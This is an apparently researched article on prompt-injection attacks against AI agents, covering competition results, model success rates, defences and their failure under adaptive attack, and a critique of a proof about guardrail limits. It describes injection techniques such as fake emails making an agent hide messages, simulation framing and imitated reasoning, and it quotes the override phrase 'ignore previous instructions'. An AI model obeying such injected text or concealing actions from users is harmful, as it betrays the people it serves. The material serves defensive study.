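| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The earlier competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked agents whose names were hidden, trying to make them leak private data, pursue forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. In one scenario, a user persuaded a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. AI systems judged the entries first, and the British and American institutes provided human experts for appeals.

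Participants successfully attacked every model in every scenario it was tested on. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

CAISI advised on the analysis of the later competition and received data from it. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants again found at least one successful attack against every model. The rules were stricter this time, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. For example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. The user gets a normal-looking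 summary and misses the deadline.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, so differences in effort probably do not explain the gap. General ability does not explain much of it either. Dziemian and colleagues compared the rates with scores on a test of scientific reasoning and found only a weak correlation (−0.31), which could easily be due to chance. Zou and colleagues had found a similar result.

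Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. If each model had had only a few weaknesses that attackers quickly used up, the success rate should have fallen.

Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But a real attacker might be able to adapt to an agent's replies over several turns, which participants could not do.

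### How well attacks transfer

If an injection worked only on the model it was written for, an attacker would need to know which model the victim used. To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but those from weaker models seldom worked on robust ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

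An attacker who does not know which model the victim uses would therefore do best to develop the injection on the strongest model available. Some attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the researchers repeated them against the same model. Even for the Claude and GPT models, where reruns did fairly well, the success rate was only about half or somewhat more.

Some attacks needed only a few changed words to work in new situations. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical entries that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The entries presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and the models treated the injected text as instructions from whoever ran the simulation. In the 2025 competition, one template with a slot for the harmful task caused violations in 58% of the scenarios Zou and colleagues tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash,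 and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

The most successful technique in the later competition was to imitate the model's private reasoning, as though the model had already considered and approved the action. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify the source of a text largely by its style. The technique's success rate was only 4.3%. Most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off, so it may work differently on models that reason before they act.

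### Published rates for current models

Newer models have long since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and resist familiar injections much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from August 2026. Direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find successful attacks, worked against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of attempts. Injections in content the agent read, such as emails and web pages, succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against the related model Terra, and 2.94% against Luna, another related model. OpenAI measured all of these rates in its own test environments. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

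Anthropic has published rates with and without its additional safeguards. The table gives the rates VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, for an agent that uses a web browser. The browser rates are for models with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Setting | Attempts counted | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | – |
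| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | Each attempt | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Each attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

With the safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments. The improvement from 31.5% to 0.5% came from software around the model, so a company that builds its own agent on the model without that software may not get the same protection.

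Anthropic describes a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, as its most robust so far on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios and contains 1,804 attacks from a competition, chosen because they transferred well between models. Gray Swan ran the test with Anthropic's standard classifiers on and its injection safeguards off. In products, Anthropic adds software that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. Its coding tool also has a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls by default.

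Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison does not measure resistance to indirect injection. Anthropic released another model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The rates above are therefore for models slightly older than the newest ones.

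### Why rates from different tests cannot be ranked

These figures do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.77%, is safer than Claude Opus 4.8, at 31.5%, or more dangerous than Opus 4.8 with safeguards, at 0.5%. The same model can have very different rates in different tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that one attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time on the benchmark from the 2025 competition, far below its 5.9% in the browser test.

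Attack success rates are hard to compare partly because testers calculate them differently. Zou and colleagues counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4%, but their overall success rate is 12.7% because they calculate it from user sessions, which can each include many attempts. Other testers count the scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, which gives a higher figure than counting attempts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate.

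Testers also disagree about what counts as success. The competition Dziemian and colleagues studied counted an attack as successful only if the model also concealed it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those, so dropping the requirement would have nearly doubled the measured success rate. The choice of judge can also affect the rate. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, reports an average success rate of 19.6% when an LLM judges the results and 15.4% when fixed rules judge the same attacks.

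A model may also be vulnerable to injection but refuse a particular task because it looks harmful. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) argues for testing with harmless tasks, which separate the ability to resist injections from the ability to recognise harmful requests. Recognising harmful requests would not help with an injection like the one in the CV.

The attackers are even harder to compare. Researchers rarely release the programs they use to generate adaptive attacks, for fear of misuse, so outsiders cannot run the same attacker against a new model. Stored attacks can be reused, but Anthropic points out that a model usually does worse on a benchmark if contestants wrote attacks against that model. It therefore reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, which makes comparisons among its own models fairer but leaves out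 some older ones.

Testers may not be measuring the model named in the results. In Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, a classifier could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those include. Test settings also affect results. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on AgentDojo with the randomness in token selection set to zero. This makes the comparison more consistent, but it removes most of the variation that could let an attack succeed when repeated.

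Comparisons within one test are more reliable because the attacks, the judge and the way of counting are the same. On Anthropic's browser test, the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. But a ranking can still depend on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model by a wide margin when participants attacked it live, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse when Dziemian and colleagues reran the stored attacks.

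For someone choosing an agent, the most relevant attack success rate would come from outsiders attacking the finished product, with its safeguards on and many attempts allowed. Gray Swan has moved toward this kind of testing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds of its indirect injection competition through August 2026, then a three-week contest paying for successful injections against agents as companies deploy them.

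## How filters and trained defences fare against adaptive attackers

As with the government's test results, how well a defence appears to work depends on the strength of the attacker. A filter or a specially trained model can stop nearly every attack in a fixed test set and still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted to beat that particular defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences this way and got past all of them, most with success rates above 90%. Newer defences do better, but strong attackers still beat them often enough to matter.

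### Blocked phrases

The simplest filter is a deny-list, in which ordinary software searches incoming text for forbidden phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and rejects any text that contains one. It takes almost no computing power and stops people who copy old attacks.

An attacker can get round a filter that blocks listed phrases by rewording the instruction, for example by telling the model that its task has changed. They can also translate the request into Welsh, misspell it, write it in a computer encoding such as Base64, or split it into pieces for the model to put together. If the application reads images, they can put the words in a picture. A capable model can follow many of these versions because it has learned from many kinds of text, while the filter only compares characters. The filter's designers can add each new version to the list, but attackers can keep producing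 others.

A deny-list also blocks harmless text that quotes a forbidden phrase. When Google searched public websites for injections, most of the first matches were harmless text of this kind.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier can catch wording that nobody has listed. Developers train a small model on examples of injections and harmless text, and the model scores each new text for how likely it is to contain an injection. The application blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector all work this way, and Google sells a similar service called Model Armor.

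Even an accurate classifier has trouble when injections are rare. Suppose an organisation processes 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 contain an injection, and its detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The detector raises 10,098 alarms, and about one in 102 is real. At a minute each, checking them all would take one person four working weeks. If the application blocks flagged documents automatically, its users lose almost 10,000 legitimate ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but also lets more injections through.

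False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read many texts for each task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, an agent that reads 20 of them has an 18% chance of being interrupted at least once.

Nasr and colleagues measured how detectors affected performance on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of them without a detector but only 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. With PromptGuard it completed 72%, but PromptGuard did little to stop attacks. AgentDojo's stock attack succeeded 26% of the time with PromptGuard and 30% without it.

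### Marking untrusted text

Another approach lets the untrusted text through but changes its appearance so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The table shows their results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, summarising documents.

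| Version | How "The meeting is on Friday" reaches the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The meeting is on Friday>>` | Down by half, from about 60% |
| Datamarking | `The^meeting^is^on^Friday` | Down from about 50% to 3.1% |
| Encoding (Base64) | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgaXMgb24gRnJpZGF5` | 0% |

The test was easy. All 1,000 documents contained variations of a single attack, which told the model to reply with only a particular keyword, and nobody adjusted the attack to the defence. Encoding also caused GPT-3.5-Turbo to make many more mistakes on ordinary tasks, because it had to decode the text first, though GPT-4 could mostly handle this.

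Hines and colleagues advised against using delimiters in practice, because an attacker who knows them can include them in the attack and appear to close the untrusted section. Datamarking that replaces spaces does not affect an attack written without spaces. They suggested inserting the marks at random places and choosing a new mark for each request, so that an attacker who learned one mark would gain nothing from it. A mark of k characters drawn from a set of N has N^k possible values, so five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million.

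They did not know why spotlighting worked. Google's researchers later tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters, and concluded in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text. If so, spotlighting may work more by garbling attacks that the model would otherwise recognise and follow than by showing the model where a text came from.

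Microsoft has since made spotlighting a feature of its Prompt Shields product. Microsoft (2025) says it uses spotlighting together with hardened system prompts and detection tools. Newer research designs such as ASIDE put the mark in the model's internal numbers instead of in the text, so an attacker cannot type it. Hines and colleagues had called for a separate channel of this kind. They compared current LLMs to old telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so callers could imitate the tones and make free calls.

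### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to favour some sources over others. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024, ranking the system prompt first, then the user, then tool results. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples in which these levels conflicted. OpenAI later added a level for developers, and its gpt-oss models use the resulting order.

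Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Start with every possible response and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, then

B becomes B ∩ C, unless no response is in both sets, in which case B stays the same.

For example, if the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request. Applied literally, though, the rule lets the model follow any injected instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher one. If an email contains an instruction to forward it to a stranger, the model can summarise the email for the user and also forward it, unless a higher instruction forbids acting on requests found in emails. Protection against indirect injection therefore requires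 a further rule that the model treat text from tools only as information.

Two other methods, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data. Like the first instruction hierarchy, they depend on the model learning a general rule from its training examples, and an attacker can look for cases those examples did not cover.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

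Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, argued that people testing LLM defences had dropped this assumption. The designers of most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against either fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated attacks.

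In each of the researchers' automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes text, tries it against the defended system, scores the result, and bases its next proposals on the best attempts. In the version they used most against injection defences, one LLM rewrites the text and another scores how close it came to succeeding, for up to 800 tries. Other versions train the attacking model by trial and error, or use the target's internal calculations where available. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

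They tested the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the results were:

| Defence | Stock attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
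| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The median covers only scenarios in which the search succeeded. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The search got round this by presenting the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request does not help if the model treats the attacker's task as part of it.

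The classifiers failed for a similar reason. Many successful injections looked like routine notes about office procedure and contained no text cancelling earlier instructions. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier in the same way.

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. It raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call both times, because the call then probably came from the tool results rather than the user. With Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without a description of how the defence worked. Given a full description, the attacking model soon found injections that took effect only during the normal run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

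The other five defences did no better:

- MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's stock attacks. The search reached 96%.
- StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried, usually because the attack imitated a system message.
- Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat it as evidence of an injection. Its designers had reported that it missed almost nothing. The attack redefined the user's task instead of replacing it, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.
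- RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks. Attacks on them succeeded 96–98% and 100% of the time.

People did even better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. In an earlier study, summarised in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

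A low attack success rate on stock attacks may be due entirely to the model rather than the defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted every stock attack with no defence added, so even a useless filter tested on it could have received a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded against the same unprotected model 75% of the time.

The search could try hundreds of times and see the detectors' confidence scores, which an attacker emailing a stranger would not see. The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be in practice. They also describe spotlighting as using delimiters, the version Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the result may not apply to random datamarking or encoding. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would overcome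 these defences, but they did not test this.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

Image recognition researchers had run into the same problem years earlier. According to Nasr and colleagues, training an image model on a fixed set of attacks gave it little protection, and only generating new attacks against the model throughout its training made it robust.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to the instruction hierarchy. Each training task has a simple high-priority instruction, such as answering only in a certain format, and a short program that checks whether the response obeys it. An attacking model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the result. The model being trained then responds to the finished attack several times, and the program's checks determine how the model's parameters change.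 As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder attacks. The researchers used programs to check responses because a model in training can learn to give responses that an AI grader wrongly accepts.

They trained GPT-5 Mini this way and paid 127 people to attack it, with bounties for success. The attackers beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one (an average of 52, compared with 33). Most of the tasks involved rules like keeping a password secret, so this is better evidence about conflicting instructions than about hijacked agents. On OpenAI's own set of injections against agents, the model resisted 100% of attacks after training, up from 44%, but those attacks were fixed in advance. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection, the share resisted rose only from 88% to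 91%.

Training for robustness made the model slightly worse in comparisons of general chat quality and lowered its score for matching users' preferences from 0.46 to 0.40. When Guo and colleagues left out the training tasks that penalize needless refusals, the model became a little more robust, but its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77% to 61%.

OpenAI then trained the attacker as well. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes "self-play", in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other, and reports that OpenAI used the resulting attacker, GPT-Red, to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection. The attacker had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns.

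How well this carries over to other attackers is less clear. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for a benchmark of indirect injections, which give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
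| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Sol did barely better than its predecessor, even though GPT-Red's direct attacks almost never worked on it. Anthropic has an interest in a comparison that its models win, but one would expect this gap between the two results if a model had learned to resist the attacker it trained against better than other attackers. Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

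### Stronger attackers in 2026

A low attack success rate on a benchmark can also become outdated when attackers get better models. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* tested this with 16 attacking agents in eight pairs that shared notes and could see each other's best results. For each of 100 scenarios, they had up to 320 tries to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Google switched off the separate defences that normally surround its Gemini models, so the test covered only the defences the models had learned in training.

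| Target | Resisted 150 tries by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Resisted 150 tries by Gemini 4 Argon | Resisted all tries by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

The weaker attacker seemed unable to break Gemini 4 Argon. Attackers that ran on Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% with the full budget. They were better at disguising the unrelated tool call as something the user's task required. The three openly released models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, each resisted attack in only 1% of scenarios at full budget.

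These attacks requested harmless actions, which probably made them easier than an attempted theft would be. The newest models are clearly harder to attack than those of 2025, but an organisation that tests only with last year's attack methods will overestimate the improvement.

Other tests in 2026 also found a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though a smaller one than Nasr and colleagues had found. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with a small Qwen model, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to half the time. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing defences, reports that those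 that do well on one benchmark often fail on others.

### A defence that held

One defence, output filtering, survived a long adaptive test. It uses ordinary software to check the model's answer before the user receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model's prompt, learning from each response. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive arrangements. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while output filtering leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

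If future attacks resembled those 15,000, the true leak rate would very probably be below 0.02%. The filter's task is easier than that of a classifier that looks for injections, because the developer knows the secret and can specify what to look for. The filter does not need to recognise an attack or judge anyone's intentions.

That also limits the method's use. An employer cannot list in advance every undeserved approval a CV screener might write, and a filter on answers does not stop an agent from sending an email before it answers. The filter also has to catch every form in which the secret could leak. Copilot's link filter was also ordinary software that checked the model's output, and EchoLeak got past it by writing the link another way.

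### What layers add

Imperfect defences can still help. Nasr and colleagues describe detectors as useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and most of the malicious injections Google found on public websites were unsophisticated. Since each defence fails on some attacks, the natural response is to combine several.

How much a classifier adds to a trained model's defences depends on whether the two fail on the same attacks. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of injections and the model obeys 10% of the injections it reads. If these failures are independent, 1% of attacks succeed. But if the model tends to obey the same injections that the classifier misses, the combined rate could be as high as 10%. An adaptive attacker searches for those injections, and Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors and still got through. *Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends detectors that rely on unrelated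 signals, since an attacker would have to evade all of them with one text.

Guo and colleagues tested a second layer by having a monitor check each of the trained model's responses for violations. Human attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks with the monitor (about 19 of 268) and 11.7% without it (about 31 of 265), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The monitor was a copy of the model it was checking, which may have limited how much it could add. It did slow down an attacking model that the researchers trained specifically to beat the defence. However, some of the extra safeguards they tried made the trained model less robust against fixed attacks and less capable.

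The benefit of additional safeguards varied widely in Anthropic's tests. With them, hardly any attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in the browser test. In the earlier computer-use test, attackers still had a better than even chance of succeeding against Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts, even with the safeguards on. Adding layers can therefore help a lot, but a buyer cannot tell how much from the number of layers.

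They also force the attacker to make more attempts. In the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts before a success from 13 to 46. The extra failures give the defender more chances to notice an attack, unless the attacker can practise elsewhere first.

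## A NIST researcher's proof about the limits of guardrails

Adaptive attackers have beaten almost every filter that researchers have tested against them, but those tests can't show whether a better filter could stop every attack. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no filter can. Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, released the manuscript in December 2025, and the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the article on 14 May 2026. On 9 June, NIST announced it as a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems instead of a "one and done" approach to security.

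Guardrails are the filters and rules that developers put around a model to block forbidden requests, answers or actions. The proof adapts a famous theorem of logic, and its central argument works, but it establishes a fact about the length of computer programs. That fact does not imply that every set of guardrails can be bypassed by some prompt.

### The policy and the checker

Vassilev begins with an organisation's policy, Π, for which prompts its AI system should block, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Ω is the set of all possible prompts, and Γ is the set that the policy forbids.

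If prompts can have any length, Γ is infinite. An attacker can lengthen any prompt in Γ by adding a harmless question in front and telling the model to disregard it. The policy would still forbid the longer prompt, so Γ has no longest prompt and cannot be finite.

The set-up also includes a checker, C, which receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. C(T, p) = 1 only if T is true and p is a valid proof of it. The checker represents guardrails of every kind, from cleaning training data to filtering answers. Real guardrails seldom check proofs. A classifier, for example, blocks a prompt when the prompt's score is above a threshold, without proving anything about the prompt.

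### Why some true statements have no proof

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every true statement about arithmetic. Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns a text's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce it. A very short program can print a million zeros. A random sequence of a million zeros and ones almost always needs a program of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

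For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, the statement in the proof is:

T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

For every n, T is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. This is because Γ is infinite, while there are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.

Now suppose that, for some forbidden prompt, the checker would accept a proof of T. A simple program could find such a prompt:

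1. Set a length limit, i, to 1.
2. Take every forbidden prompt and every possible proof up to length i, and run the checker on each pair to see whether the proof establishes T for that prompt.
3. If the checker accepts a pair, print the prompt and stop. Otherwise, increase i by 1 and return to step 2.

The number n appears only once in this program and takes about log₂ n bits to write. The rest of the program, including the checker, has a fixed length. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits. Any prompt it printed would therefore have a program of about 10,020 bits, even though the checker had accepted a proof that every program printing that prompt is longer than a million bits.

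A checker that accepts only valid proofs can't make that mistake, so the search must run forever. For large enough n, T therefore has no proof for any forbidden prompt, even though the claim is true of infinitely many.

### From program length to guardrails

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy". NIST likewise announced that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. But the statement shown to be unprovable is about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, and a guardrail only has to determine whether the policy forbids that prompt.

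The manuscript uses the symbol T for two different statements. When Vassilev introduces the checker, the example of T is the statement that the policy forbids x. In the proof, T is the statement about program length. Showing that the statement about program length has no proof does not show that the statement about the policy has none.

For example, suppose a policy forbids every prompt that starts with the word "bomb". The proof applies to these infinitely many prompts, so no checker can establish that any of them has a complexity above some large n. But a filter can block them all by reading the first word. A filter that blocks every prompt would also stop all the forbidden ones, but it would make the system useless.

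Another difficulty is that step 2 of the search program goes through only the forbidden prompts, up to a given length. A program that can do this can also tell whether the policy forbids any particular prompt, so the proof as written assumes that a perfect filter exists. Searching all texts instead, as in Chaitin's theorem, easily fixes this, but then the policy plays no part in the argument. Vassilev in fact applies the same proof to all of Ω, including harmless prompts, to conclude that there are truths no AI system can ever prove.

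*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on this work and makes the gap easier to see. Hasan's unprovable statement combines two claims, that a case complies with a policy and that its complexity is greater than n. Chaitin's argument rules out a proof of the second claim, and therefore of the combined statement, but the first claim may still be easy to prove. Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of high complexity. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, which is possible only where compliance can be proved.

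The abstract of Vassilev's published article no longer mentions Gödel but still claims the same limits on security. Neither that abstract nor NIST's announcement explains why a prompt's complexity should determine whether a guardrail can block it. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports the conclusion as proved and does not mention this missing explanation.

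### What the conclusion would need

Two further premises would be enough to show that every guardrail lets at least one forbidden prompt through. The first is that no program can correctly sort all prompts into forbidden and harmless, and the second is that the guardrail must let every harmless prompt through. A guardrail that did this and also blocked every forbidden prompt would be the sorting program that the first premise rules out. Without the second premise, a designer could block anything doubtful. A forbidden prompt that gets through may still not produce a harmful answer, since the model may refuse or may not know the answer.

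Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, state the requirement about harmless prompts explicitly. They study a defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them, and assume a score for how unsafe the result of each prompt is. They prove that the defence cannot have all three of these properties:

- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
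- It brings every prompt's score below the safety threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a series of ever more similar prompts scores 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. All of them are safe, so the defence leaves them unchanged. Now suppose the series approaches a prompt that scores exactly 0.5, which is not below the threshold. Because the defence treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave that prompt unchanged too.

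This argument has no gap like Vassilev's, and Bhatt and colleagues checked it with the proof language Lean. But it shows only that a borderline prompt gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, they need a further assumption about how steeply the score rises. The theorem also assumes that prompts vary continuously, whereas real prompts consist of separate tokens. It does not cover classifiers that reject prompts, filters on the model's answers, safety training or human review.

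Vassilev makes a more persuasive argument outside the proof. Human language is ambiguous, and a request to explain how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. Attackers can add to the ambiguity with role play, metaphor or extreme politeness, or by approaching a forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation. This is a good reason to expect guardrails to make mistakes, but it is not part of the proof, which assumes that every prompt is definitely either inside or outside Γ.

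### Prompts of limited length

A real model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A table could in principle list the right verdict for each one, but nobody could build it, since even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^50 different prompts. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test them all, but simple arithmetic is enough to show this.

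The manuscript includes a separate proof for finite windows, with two cases. In the first, programs of n bits or less can produce every forbidden prompt. T is then false for all of them, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to accept T as satisfying the theorem, even though a checker that rejects a false statement is working correctly.

In the second case, T is true for at least one forbidden prompt, and the proof relies on n growing until it is much larger than the search program. A finite window limits how large n can get, because a program can always contain the whole prompt and print it. If the window is a million tokens, with Vassilev's average of four characters per token and eight bits per character, the longest prompts have about 32 million bits. Once n is well above that, T is false for every prompt.

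The contradiction therefore arises only if the search program, including the checker, is shorter than about 32 million bits. A basic proof checker could be short enough, but a guardrail that runs on a model with billions of parameters would be far too long. Vassilev treats the length of the fixed part as "out of scope", so the proof does not show that the theorem holds for every checker with a finite window.

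### Forbidden requests and injected instructions

Vassilev writes about jailbreaking, where it makes sense to define the policy as a set of forbidden prompts because some information, such as bomb-making instructions, is dangerous whoever asks for it.

An indirect injection, by contrast, can be an ordinary request that is harmful only because of who wrote it, so even a perfect filter for forbidden requests would leave an email assistant vulnerable.

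A policy could cover this case if it applied to the whole prompt, if each part were reliably labeled with its source, and if the policy specified which requests were allowed from each source. It would then be hard to get the system to follow the labels, which is the problem Pant and colleagues and the NCSC address. Vassilev mentions retrieved documents only briefly, as a source of ambiguity that can confuse a guardrail.

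### A gatekeeper for an agent's programs

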